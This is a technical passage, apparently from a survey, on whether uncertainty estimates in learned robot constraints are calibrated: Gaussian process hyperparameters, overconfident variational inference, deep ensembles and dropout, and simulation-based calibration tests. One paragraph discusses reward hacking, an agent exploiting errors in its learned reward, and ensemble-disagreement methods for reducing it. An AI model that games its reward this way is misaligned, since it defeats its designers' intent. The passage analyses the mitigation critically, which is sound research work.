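The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how strongly its values at two points are correlated. Chou, Wang and Berenson use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which in one dimension is

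$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal standard deviation $s$ sets how large the values of $g$ typically are, and the lengthscale $\ell$ how quickly they vary.

This kernel generates only extremely smooth functions, whose values on a short stretch of a line determine them along the entire line. If such a function changes sign across one straight side of a box, from forbidden to allowed, it must also change sign across the line extending that side past the corner, where everything nearby should be allowed. So no function from the process has exactly a box as its forbidden region, and the prior gives a box-shaped obstacle probability zero. The process can still approximate a box closely. When Chou, Wang and Berenson fitted it to two boxes, it captured the general shape but added ripples, which they attribute to the kernel's bias toward smooth functions.

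The ripples don't make the learner less certain. For given values of $s$ and $\ell$, the posterior variance depends on where the tight points are, but not on the values or gradients recorded there. A poor fit can therefore widen the uncertainty only by changing the estimates of $s$ and $\ell$.

Those estimates matter a great deal. Suppose a tight point lies at 0, and $g$ falls away from the obstacle with a slope of 1 per metre. With $s = 1$, the posterior at a distance of $r$ metres has

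$$\text{mean } -r\,e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}, \qquad \text{variance } 1-\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\ell^2}\right)e^{-r^2/\ell^2}.$$

If the learner assumes a lengthscale of 2 metres, a point 2 metres away has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The computed risk that the point is forbidden is then 0.9%, so it passes a 1% limit. If the correct lengthscale is 1 metre, the mean is −0.27, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the risk is 39%.

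Chou, Wang and Berenson choose these settings, called hyperparameters, by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all functions in the process. The planner then treats the estimates as exact. They also add a penalty to the training objective, because a normal distribution gives every value some probability and so can't guarantee that the demonstrated states are safe. For $R$ demonstrated states with posterior means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the penalty is

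$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \max\big(\mu(x_i) + \rho\,\sigma(x_i),\,0\big),$$

where the designer chooses the margin $\rho$.

Suppose a demonstrator passed through the point 2 metres from the tight point, and $\rho$ is 2. This state contributes 1.64 to the sum if the lengthscale is 1 metre, and nothing if it is 2 metres. Bayes' rule would also favour the longer lengthscale, since the state turned out to be safe, but only by 1.6 to 1 (99% against 61%). The penalty's strength depends instead on $\rho$ and on the penalty's weight in the training objective. If training lengthens $\ell$ in response, the stated uncertainty shrinks elsewhere on the map too, including places nobody went.

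The method can also get the sizes of the gradients wrong, because the KKT conditions determine only their directions and the method sets the sizes by convention. The convention doesn't change the direction of the boundary, but it does affect the computed risk. In the example with a lengthscale of 2 metres, a slope of 0.5 would give a risk of 12% instead of 0.9%. A different value of $s$ could compensate if all the gradients were too large by the same factor, but not if the factor varied from point to point.

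### What the experiments tested

Chou, Wang and Berenson compared the learned and true constraints state by state in five simulated tasks. The false-safe rate is the percentage of states that the learned constraint calls safe although they are forbidden, and the false-unsafe rate is the percentage it calls forbidden although they are safe. They calculated both rates from the posterior mean alone and with a safety margin of up to 2.33 standard deviations. For comparison, they tested an earlier method that builds the forbidden region from boxes, and a neural network trained on the same tight points and gradients.

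| Task (demonstrations) | False-safe, mean | False-unsafe, mean | False-safe, 2 standard deviations | False-unsafe, 2 standard deviations | False-safe, boxes | False-safe, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a cup (4) | 0.004% | 0.022% | 0.000% | 3.532% | 22.616% | 52.706% |
| Car on hills (9) | 1.741% | 0.424% | 0.071% | 64.807% | 5.947% | 15.555% |
| Quadrotor, two boxes (24) | 3.230% | 1.648% | 0.189% | 86.641% | 0.000% | 10.859% |
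| Quadrotor, tree (25) | 0.593% | 0.729% | 0.004% | 31.412% | 14.867% | 23.427% |
| Three-link arm (50) | 1.403% | 0.658% | 0.012% | 70.644% | 17.179% | 15.029% |

The Gaussian process recovered irregular shapes far better than either alternative. The box method did best only where the obstacles were two boxes, and the experimenters had given it that information. The safety margin removed almost all false-safe errors but greatly increased false-unsafe errors. Around the tree, the false-safe rate fell from 0.593% to 0.004%, while the false-unsafe rate rose from 0.729% to 31.412%. This happens because the process has so much uncertainty far from any tight point that adding the margin causes free space to be classified as unsafe. Chou, Wang and Berenson regard this caution as potentially desirable, although they also list restricting the robot unnecessarily as a limitation of the method.

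These rates don't show whether a plan accepted at 90% safety is safe 90% of the time. The risk of a whole path depends on whether the errors tend to occur together. At a rate of 0.593% per state, a path of 100 states would have a risk of 45% if the errors were independent and 0.593% if they always occurred together. The planner also doesn't pick states at random. On a map of 100,000 states, a rate of 0.004% means four states, and if these lie in a gap that shortens the route, the planner may use them every time.

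The rates can also overstate the danger. Many of the errors were deep inside obstacles, where the demonstrators could provide no data. A robot has to cross an obstacle's boundary to get there, and the planner would normally reject that crossing unless the robot's steps were long enough to jump over the boundary.

The direct evidence for the 90% guarantee is five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree, which all satisfied the true constraint. The paper also shows two plans for the arm. If the violation rate were exactly 10%, eleven independent plans would all be safe 31% of the time, and if it were 20%, they would all be safe 9% of the time. But the plans were not independent, because all the plans for a given task used the same fitted constraint.

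### Measured failures and partial repairs

*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) explains why point estimates of the hyperparameters tend to cause problems when data are scarce. Short and long lengthscales can then fit the data about equally well, so the marginal likelihood is nearly flat around its maximum. The estimated lengthscale may be too long, in which case the error bound widens too slowly away from the data. Constraint learning is vulnerable to this problem because its tight points are few and all lie on the boundary.

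Their remedy is to find a range of lengthscales that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability, and to compute the standard deviation using the shortest lengthscale in that range. For ordinary measurements of a function, they prove that a sufficiently widened bound covers the whole function with a stated probability. The proof still assumes that the function is a sample from a process with the chosen kernel type, so the bound protects against a wrong lengthscale but not against an obstacle that the kernel rules out.

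The theoretical bound was too wide to be practical, so the experiments used a fixed margin of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, standard deviations. If a normal model were correct, its errors would exceed this margin 16% of the time. On robot-arm measurements with 850 training points, errors exceeded the margin at 98% of test points for the standard method, 76% for a fully Bayesian method that averaged over hyperparameters, and 8% for the robust method. With 10,000 training points, the standard method still failed at 97% of test points and the robust one at 1%. The test measurements were noisy, which may account for some of these failures. On Boston house prices, even the robust method failed 19% of the time with 50 training points and 35% with 450.

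In the example with the tight point, suppose the plausible lengthscales run from 1 to 2 metres. Using the standard deviation for 1 metre but keeping the mean for 2 metres raises the computed risk from 0.9% to 10%. The learner would now reject the point, but the computed risk would still be below the correct 39%, because the mean was wrong too. The full theorem includes a term for this error in the mean, which is partly why its bound is so wide.

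*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that search for a machine's best setting while avoiding dangerous ones. Their guarantees apply to one fixed function, which is what a robot facing a real obstacle needs, and require the error to stay within $\beta_t$ posterior standard deviations everywhere and at all times $t$. The correct $\beta_t$ depends on the function's norm in the space associated with the kernel, a measure of how large and irregular the function is. Engineers can rarely derive a bound on this norm from what they know. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of the widely used SafeOpt algorithm and its variants had therefore replaced $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, which invalidated the guarantee. For a box and an RBF kernel, no finite bound on the norm could be correct, for the same reason that the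 process can't generate a box.

One of their repairs, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes a valid $\beta_t$ but still needs a bound on the norm. Another, LoSBO, guarantees safety using only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change. With that limit, if a machine setting is safe by a measured margin, nearby settings must be safe too. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to constraints learned from tight points, where the margin is zero. A learner that also had a limit on how quickly the gradient can change could certify a small region on the safe side of each tight point, but somebody would have to supply that limit too.

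*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops all assumptions about the constraint function in exchange for a nonzero violation rate that the user can control. The algorithm needs feedback on whether the solutions it tries are safe. Recordings of careful demonstrators don't provide this feedback for places the demonstrators avoided, so a robot would have to go there to get it.

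## When approximate inference is overconfident

A learner with the right hypothesis class, demonstrator model and prior can still miscalculate the posterior. With dozens of interacting parameters or a neural network, the learner has to replace the exact posterior $p$ with an approximation $q$, and the planner checks its chance constraint against $q$.

### How close the approximation must be

Let $B$ be the set of constraints that a plan breaks. The total-variation distance between $p$ and $q$ limits how far the computed risk can fall short of the exact one:

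$$p(B) \;\le\; q(B) + \mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

If the distance is 0.5%, the planner can guarantee a risk of at most 1% by accepting only plans with a computed risk of at most 0.5%. If the distance is more than 1%, this bound can't establish that guarantee for any plan, even one with a computed risk of zero.

That is a demanding standard. For a normal posterior, an error in the mean of a fortieth of a standard deviation uses up the whole 1%, and so does a standard deviation that is 2% too small. But the bound covers the worst possible event, and the error in risk is smaller for most plans. With a standard deviation 2% too small, a plan with a computed risk of 1% has an exact risk of 1.13%, which a designer could probably accept. However, common methods can make much larger errors, and the distance is usually as hard to compute as the posterior.

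### Why variational inference leaves out probability

Variational inference starts from a family of simple distributions and looks for the member $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(\theta)\,\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid D)}\,d\theta.$$

*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) attributes the popularity of this direction largely to convenience. The difficult integral in Bayes' rule only adds a constant, which the algorithm can ignore, and the algorithm only needs averages over $q$, which is easy to sample.

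The same direction makes $q$ too narrow. The objective weights each constraint by its probability under $q$. It therefore heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but barely penalizes leaving out a region where the posterior has plenty, because that region gets almost no weight.

Suppose the demonstrations leave two equally probable positions for an obstacle, on opposite sides of a room, and the learner approximates the posterior with a single narrow normal distribution. That distribution can cover one position and assign almost no probability to the other, with a divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A plan that drives through the omitted position then has a computed risk of almost zero, but its risk under the exact posterior is 50%. Huggins and colleagues note that divergences for variational approximations easily range from 1 to nearly 500, so 0.69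 is low by practical standards.

A known divergence does limit the error for a single plan, because the two distributions can't disagree more about $B$ than they do overall:

$$q(B)\log\frac{q(B)}{p(B)} + \big(1-q(B)\big)\log\frac{1-q(B)}{1-p(B)} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

With a computed risk of 1%, a divergence of 1 allows an exact risk of up to 65%. To keep the exact risk below 2%, the divergence would have to be below about 0.003.

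Huggins and colleagues also construct cases in which the divergence stays below 0.12 but the exact variance is arbitrarily many times larger than the approximate variance. The approximation is a standard normal distribution, and the posterior is a $t$-distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails. A planner that used the normal curve to set a margin for 1% risk would face a risk of about 7% under the exact posterior.

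### Two parameters that err together

The usual family in variational inference treats all parameters as independent, an assumption known as mean field. For constraints this is often wrong. Suppose a robot has to pass under a sloping beam, and the constraint parameters are the heights of its two ends. A camera recorded the demonstrations, and an error in its calibration would shift both heights in the same direction. The exact posterior is normal, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 centimetres for each height and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. Its covariance matrix and the inverse are

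$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\rho\\ -\rho & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner approximates this with two independent normal distributions whose variances are $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$. The best means are the exact ones. What remains of the divergence, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\psi_1+\psi_2}{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)} - \log\psi_1 - \log\psi_2\right].$$

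Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\psi_1 = \psi_2 = \sigma^2(1-\rho^2) = 0.19\,\sigma^2.$$

This is the variance one height would have if the robot knew the other exactly. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that the same holds for any number of normally distributed parameters, and that the approximation never overestimates a variance in this setting.

The learner therefore computes a standard deviation of 4.4 centimetres instead of 10. To pass under one end of the beam at a 1% risk, the robot keeps 10.1 centimetres below the estimated height when it needs 23.3. The exact risk is

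$$\Phi\big(-2.326\sqrt{0.19}\big) \approx 15.5\%.$$

Passing under the middle is worse, because the height there depends on the sum of the two parameters. The exact variance of the sum is $3.8\,\sigma^2$, but the learner computes $0.38\,\sigma^2$. If the robot instead uses the beam as a rail and has to respect a limit on the rail's slope, the risk depends on the difference between the parameters. The exact variance of the difference is $0.2\,\sigma^2$, but the learner again computes $0.38\,\sigma^2$, so the robot is too cautious. The table gives the exact risk of plans with a computed risk of 1%, for this approximation and for one that has the correct variance for each height but still ignores the correlation.

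| The plan depends on | Mean field, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | Independent, with correct variances |
|---|---|---|
| The height of one end | 15.5% | 1% |
| The height of the middle | 23% | 4.6% |
| The slope | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

The problem gets worse with more parameters. Margossian and Saul show that if all pairs of parameters have the same correlation $\rho$, each computed variance approaches $1-\rho$ times the exact one as the number of parameters grows. If the learner computes a 1% risk for a plan that depends on the average of ten heights, and each pair of heights has a correlation of 0.9, the exact risk is 40%. The divergence per parameter approaches zero, so the quantity that the algorithm minimises is a poor indicator of this error. The proofs cover only normal posteriors. On other examples from the Bayesian literature, Margossian and Saul found that the approximation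 underestimated variances on average, but not in every case.

Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, gives the last column of the table, but it requires averages over the exact posterior, which the learner couldn't compute. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that whichever divergence is used, an approximation that treats correlated parameters as independent can match at most one of three things: the variance of each parameter, its precision (for normal posteriors, the inverse of its variance when all the others are known), or the generalized variance, which measures the overall volume of the distribution. Some divergences give variances of zero or infinity.

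A normal approximation with a full covariance matrix would solve the beam example. For the 30 obstacle parameters in Chou and colleagues' quadrotor maze, it would need 465 variances and covariances instead of 30 variances. It would also have to approximate a posterior that is uniform over a union of boxes, with sharp edges that no normal distribution has.

### What a check of the approximation can certify

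Huggins and colleagues developed a way to check a variational approximation after fitting it, by computing a lower and an upper bound on the logarithm of the integral in Bayes' rule. The gap between the bounds gives a number $\delta$ that limits how much the ratio $p/q$ can vary. Together with the spread of $q$, $\delta$ also limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If that distance is at most $w$, the means of the two distributions differ by at most $w$, and so do the standard deviations of each parameter.

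A violation probability is harder to certify because the distance bound only covers quantities that change gradually, and a plan goes from safe to unsafe in a single jump at the constraint boundary. Replacing the jump with a ramp of width $r$ bounds the exact risk by $w/r$ plus the computed probability that the plan breaks the constraint or comes within $r$ of doing so. In the most accurate approximation that Huggins and colleagues tested, $w$ was 0.39 and the posterior's spread was 0.93. Reducing $w/r$ to 0.5% would require a ramp 78 units wide, more than eighty times the spread.

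Their number $\delta$ is more useful here. It limits the variance of $p/q$ under $q$ to $e^\delta - 1$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$p(B) \;\le\; q(B) + \sqrt{(e^{\delta}-1)\,q(B)\,\big(1-q(B)\big)}.$$

The same test was applied to a regression with two strongly correlated unknowns and 25 observations. An approximation with a full covariance matrix gave $\delta = 0.006$. A computed risk of 1% would then correspond to a risk of at most 1.8% under the exact posterior, and a planner could keep that risk within 1% by limiting the computed risk to 0.47%. An approximation that treated the parameters as independent gave $\delta = 8.7$, which puts the bound above 100%. It was right to reject this approximation, because its standard deviations were off by a total of 0.73.

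An approximation can be good even when its certificate is bad. In a model of treatment effects at eight schools, the posterior had a spread of about 10. The distance bound was 15, but the errors in the means and standard deviations were only 0.14 and 0.03.

A favorable certificate can also be wrong, because the algorithm estimates both bounds from random draws from $q$. In the example with two obstacle positions, the draws would all fall near the position that $q$ covers. The two estimates would then nearly coincide, making $\delta$ appear close to zero when it is actually enormous. Huggins and colleagues recommend heavy-tailed approximations and first check how unevenly the draws are weighted, but these measures help only if some draws reach the region that $q$ misses.

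### Ensembles and dropout

For neural networks, engineers often replace the posterior with a deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes training several networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A constraint learner could then use the share of networks that classify some state on a plan's path as forbidden as the violation probability. Dropout needs only one network. It switches off randomly chosen units during both training and prediction, so repeated passes give different answers.

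The exact posterior covers all constraints that fit the demonstrations, weighted by the prior. An ensemble contains only the few solutions that training found, and these tend to agree where there are no data. If every demonstrator carried a light load, for example, the exact posterior for the effect of a heavy load stays as wide as the prior. For a network, a heavy load is an input that was zero in every training example, so the gradient for the weights attached to it is also zero. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. If they shrink, all the networks predict that a heavy load has no effect, although the data contain no evidence for this.

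*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that neither ensembles nor dropout compares a new input with the training data. They flag an unfamiliar input only if their members make different predictions for it, and members with similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

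Another weakness of dropout is that its uncertainty estimate depends on the dropout rate $d$, which the designer chooses, and may not shrink with more data. If dropout removes the only weight $w$ in a network with probability $d$ and scales it up by $1/(1-d)$ otherwise, the weight's standard deviation is $w\sqrt{d/(1-d)}$. For $d = 10\%$, that is a third of $w$, whether the network has learned from five demonstrations or 5,000. The relationship is more complicated in larger networks, but $d$ still affects the uncertainty estimate.

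Recent evidence on ensembles is mixed. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the de facto gold standard because they beat approximate Bayesian methods on calibration in benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, but adds that their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that pass information between connected points. The members barely disagreed on any data set, and almost all the ensemble's benefit came from averaging predictions. A Bayesian network did better on one data set, so the architecture only partly explains the failure.

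In a simple synthetic test in *Position* (2025), the average prediction of an ensemble of networks was biased. The resulting errors showed up in the ensemble's estimate of observation noise, although there was almost no noise, and not as disagreement between its members, which stayed low. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) notes that much of the intuition about ensembles comes from models too small to memorise their training data and may not apply to modern networks.

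Some methods nevertheless rely on disagreement as a safety signal. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to a learned reward where an ensemble or the human annotators disagree. In simulations this reduced reward hacking, where an agent exploits errors in its reward, by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. This is reasonable when a lack of data makes the ensemble's networks diverge. In the load example, however, the function would have to allow for a large error even when disagreement is zero, which would leave little reason to trust any reward.

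### How many draws a 1% limit needs

Suppose an ensemble had none of these problems and its members were independent draws from the exact posterior. A small ensemble would still be too coarse for a 1% limit. If a plan has violation probability $v$, all $N$ members call it safe with probability $(1-v)^N$. The largest $v$ for which this happens at least 5% of the time is

$$v_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

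Five members that all approve a plan therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation probabilities above 45%. The limit falls to 26% with ten members, 5.8% with 50 and 3% with 100. A limit of 1% requires 299 draws without a violation.

The learner could instead fit a normal distribution to the members' estimates of a limit and leave a margin of 2.33 standard deviations. This makes better use of each draw if the posterior is normal. But five draws give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and the average risk is 5% instead of 1%.

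The planner's search raises the number of draws required again. Suppose it tests 1,000 plans on the same 299 draws, and each plan has a violation probability of 2%. Any one plan passes only 0.24% of the time, but if the plans break unrelated constraints, at least one passes 91% of the time. With 986 draws, the chance that any of 1,000 plans with a risk above 1% passes is at most 5%. The planner could instead choose a plan first and then test it on 299 new draws.

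Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method that Papadimitriou and colleagues use to infer constraints, can draw hundreds of samples with little computation, but successive samples resemble each other. If only every hundredth sample counts as a new draw, 299 draws take about 30,000 steps. Huggins and colleagues note that the guarantees for such methods typically hold only in the limit of long running times. In the example with two obstacle positions, a chain that moves from one to the other about once in a million steps would miss the second position in 90% of runs of 100,000 steps. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal this if at least one starts near the missing position. Simulation-based calibration, which repeats the inference on data generated from known constraints, can also reveal it.

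### Neural constraint learners with a stated confidence

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a neural variational method that infers a distribution over constraints but then uses the mean constraint. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a mean doesn't reflect how many demonstrations support it. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level $\lambda$ and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$.

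For each trajectory $\tau$, the method considers a number $\phi(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, which in their driving example is the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe. A neural network compares $\tau$ with every expert trajectory and turns each comparison into fractional counts for and against its being allowed. The totals determine a beta distribution for $\phi(\tau)$. Instead of the mean, the method uses a low quantile $\phi^*(\tau)$, chosen so that

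$$\Pr\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) \ge \lambda.$$

With four counts in favour and none against, the mean is 83%, but $\phi^*$ is 79% at 70% confidence and 63% at 90% confidence. With nineteen counts in favour, these quantiles rise to 94% and 89%. More evidence allows a looser constraint at the same confidence.

This procedure would be sound if the beta distribution were the exact posterior. But the method trains the network to maximize the likelihood of the expert trajectories, with $\phi^*$ in place of $\phi$. That likelihood depends on the beta distribution only through $\phi^*$, so a sufficiently flexible network could fit nearly the same $\phi^*$ at every confidence level by moving or narrowing the distribution. The training objective therefore doesn't ensure that 70% confidence is correct 70% of the time.

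In practice, raising the confidence level lowered both the violation rate and the reward when Subramanian and colleagues tested levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a simulated walking robot with 150 expert trajectories. At 70%, the trained policies violated the constraint in fewer than 30% of trajectories in four of five simulated robot environments; the exception was a pendulum task on which all the methods did badly. At 80%, the walking robot's violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 expert trajectories.

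Subramanian and colleagues treat these violation rates as confirmation of the stated confidence, which is about how often the learned constraint is strict enough. The rates instead measure how often a policy breaks the true constraint. If every training run produced a constraint that was too loose, but the policy broke the true constraint in only 20% of trajectories, the method would still pass the test at 70% confidence. A direct test would repeat the training with new demonstrations and count how many of the learned constraints permit something forbidden. Each experiment had 50 training runs, so even if none of the learned constraints had been too loose, the result would support only a failure rate below 5.8%.

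An appendix checks calibration by sorting 250 allowed and 250 forbidden trajectories into five groups by predicted probability and comparing predictions with outcomes in each group. The new method had a smaller average error than the variational one in four environments and a similar error in the pendulum task. The check tests the predicted probabilities for individual trajectories rather than $\lambda$, and it is too coarse for strict limits because predicted risks of 1% and 15% fall into the same group. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that a policy will respect the true constraint.

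Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use uncertainty to improve training instead of stating a confidence level. To deal with randomness in the environment, their method predicts the whole distribution of an episode's total cost and can limit the average over the worst quarter of outcomes. To deal with a lack of data, it runs the constraint network $M$ times with dropout and computes

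$$H\big[p(\Phi \mid \tau, D)\big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p(\Phi \mid \tau; \omega_m)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the label "allowed" or "forbidden", $\omega_m$ are the weights left in run $m$, and the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a prediction is. The result is large if individual runs are confident but contradict each other, and zero if they all agree, including when they are all wrong.

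The training objective penalises this quantity, so a low final value is partly a product of training and doesn't prove that the constraint is well known. The method also trains on generated trajectories that resemble those of the expert and the current policy. These can make the network's predictions smoother, but they come from a model of data the learner already had, so, like demonstrations counted twice, they add no evidence about the true constraint.

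The method did make the agents safer. In three grid worlds where 1% of actions were random, its violation rates were 13%, 9% and 34%, compared with 35%, 33% and 45% for the variational method. When 0.1% of actions were random, its rates were 9%, 7% and 38%, again the lowest of the five methods in every grid. These rates are still far above 1%, and Xu and Liu compare violation rates and rewards without stating a probability that the rates could be checked against. They ran each of their simulated robot experiments with four random seeds. Even if all four runs had learned a safe constraint, the formula for draws without a violation would allow a failure rate of up to 53%.

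## Detecting undercoverage by experiment

A tester has to know the true constraint to measure how often accepted plans break it, so most such tests use simulations. If the tester draws true constraints from the learner's prior and generates demonstrations from the learner's demonstrator model, every assumption holds by design, and the test can detect only computational errors. To detect a wrong hypothesis class, demonstrator model or prior, the tester has to get the constraints or demonstrations from another source.

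### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a general test of the computation. For an inferred constraint, it works as follows:

1. Draw a true constraint from the prior.
2. Simulate a set of demonstrations from the demonstrator model under that constraint.
3. Run the learner on these demonstrations and take $L$ draws from the posterior it computes.
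4. Choose a number that describes a constraint, such as the distance to the wall, and count how many of the $L$ draws have a smaller value than the true constraint. This count is the rank, and it lies between 0 and $L$.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the demonstrations, the true constraint is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the computation is exact, the $L$ samples are draws from the same posterior, so all $L+1$ ranks are equally likely and the histogram should be flat apart from chance variation.

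If the computed posterior is too narrow, the truth too often lies below or above almost all the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the draws tend to be too large, the ranks cluster at the low end. This is the dangerous direction in the wall example, because the learner places the wall too far away.

In the sloping beam example, the learner ignored the correlation between the heights of the two ends and computed a standard deviation of 4.4 centimetres for each instead of 10. The true height of one end should lie below all 99 draws in 1% of data sets, but it does so in about 14%. In a test with 1,000 repetitions, the leftmost bar would therefore reach about 140. With an exact posterior, it would stay between 3 and 19 in 99% of such tests.

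The result depends on the number chosen in step 4. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) makes this point in its subtitle. If the learner gives each end of the beam the correct variance but still ignores the correlation, the histograms for the two ends are flat, yet a plan to pass under the middle at a computed risk of 1% has an exact risk of 4.6%. Only a histogram for the height of the middle would reveal the error. Testers should therefore rank the quantities that the robot's plans depend on.

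A test of a 1% limit also needs many repetitions. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 per bar, so a histogram with bars that each cover 1% needs 2,000 runs of the inference. In one of their experiments, which ran a linear regression 10,000 times, a sampling method passed, but an automatic form of variational inference produced a strongly lopsided histogram for the slope. Draws from a Markov chain need thinning first, because their correlation raises both ends of the histogram even when the chain is correct. A computer must be able to draw from the prior, so a tester would have to cut off the $1/\theta$ prior of the wall example, say at 1 and 100 metres.

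An algorithm may work for most constraints under the prior and still fail on the demonstrations at hand. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a version of simulation-based calibration that validates the computation for the observed data, and tests it on three models, one of which uses neural networks.

### Expected coverage

A related test counts how often a region with a stated posterior probability contains the truth. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, draw $n$ pairs of a true parameter $\theta_i^*$ and a data set $D_i$ from the model, and estimate the expected coverage as

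$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\theta_i^* \in C_{1-\alpha}(D_i)\big],$$

where $C_{1-\alpha}(D_i)$ is the smallest region to which the computed posterior gives probability $1-\alpha$. If the 95% regions contain the truth less than 95% of the time, the posterior is overconfident. For a chance constraint, the tester would instead count how often the accepted plan breaks the true constraint. Chou and colleagues' histogram of 500,000 trials was a test of this kind.

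Hermans and colleagues studied inference methods for scientific simulators whose likelihood can't be computed directly. They tested seven algorithms on seven problems, from modeling a queue to estimating the masses of colliding black holes, with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations for inference. Each algorithm produced overconfident posteriors on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worst with few simulations, but many simulations didn't guarantee good coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five networks consistently raised coverage above that of a typical single network, although the average could still be overconfident.

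The tests took a lot of computation. Some of the algorithms train one network that can then handle any data set, and checking these on at least 5,000 new data sets took about 200 days of processor time per method. The other algorithms start afresh for each data set, and checking them on only 300 took about 2,800 days. Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning would also be slow to test, because it runs a new Markov chain for each set of demonstrations. With 300 data sets, a 1% limit allows three expected violations, too few to distinguish reliably from the six expected at 2%. The highest level in the study was 95%, so its results don't directly show how the algorithms behave at 99%.

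Good coverage doesn't show that a posterior is useful. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned its prior would have exactly the right expected coverage. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much information the posterior has gained from the data.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024), a dissertation that continues this work, shows how easily an inaccurate posterior can go unnoticed. Delaunoy trained four kinds of neural estimator on the same 10,000 simulations of a falling feather to infer gravity and air resistance. Plots of their posteriors against known true values looked reasonable, but simulation-based calibration with 1,000 data sets rejected three of the four at the 1% significance level. The fourth may also be wrong, because a failure to reject doesn't prove that an approximation is exact. Delaunoy also describes a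 variant that ranks draws by their distance from a random reference point. With unlimited repetitions, a flat histogram in this variant does imply an exact posterior. For estimators that fail, the dissertation develops a training penalty, called balancing, that favours calibrated or underconfident posteriors.

### True constraints outside the model

All these tests assume that the simulator matches reality. Talts and colleagues show what happens when the truths come from elsewhere. They drew the true coefficients of a regression from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but fitted the model with a prior whose standard deviation was 1. The histogram became U-shaped, as one would expect even from an exact computation. The same idea can test the hypothesis class and the demonstrator model. A full protocol for an inferred constraint has six steps:

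1. For each assumption, choose truths that break it by a known amount. Examples are a limit that depends on the load, a curved obstacle for a learner that knows only boxes, and drivers who overshoot 5% of the time. Add a control in which every assumption holds and the truths come from the prior.
2. For each truth, generate many independent sets of demonstrations.
3. Run the complete learner on each set, including any fitting of hyperparameters.
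4. Plan at several nominal levels, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, with the planner that the robot will use.
5. Check every accepted plan against the true constraint. Also record how often the planner finds no acceptable plan, since a robot that never moves never violates anything.
6. Plot the actual violation rate against the nominal level, separately for each truth.

The control should lie on or below the diagonal if the model and the computation are right. For a single fixed constraint, a point above the diagonal does not necessarily indicate an error, because Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior (*Bayesian Workflow*, 2020). Without the control, a tester could wrongly blame the hypothesis class in a case like the building with the unusually near wall.

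Testing several nominal levels helps identify the error. The table compares three cases: the wall example with 20 demonstrators and no effect of load, the same example with an effect of load, and a plan to pass under one end of the beam.

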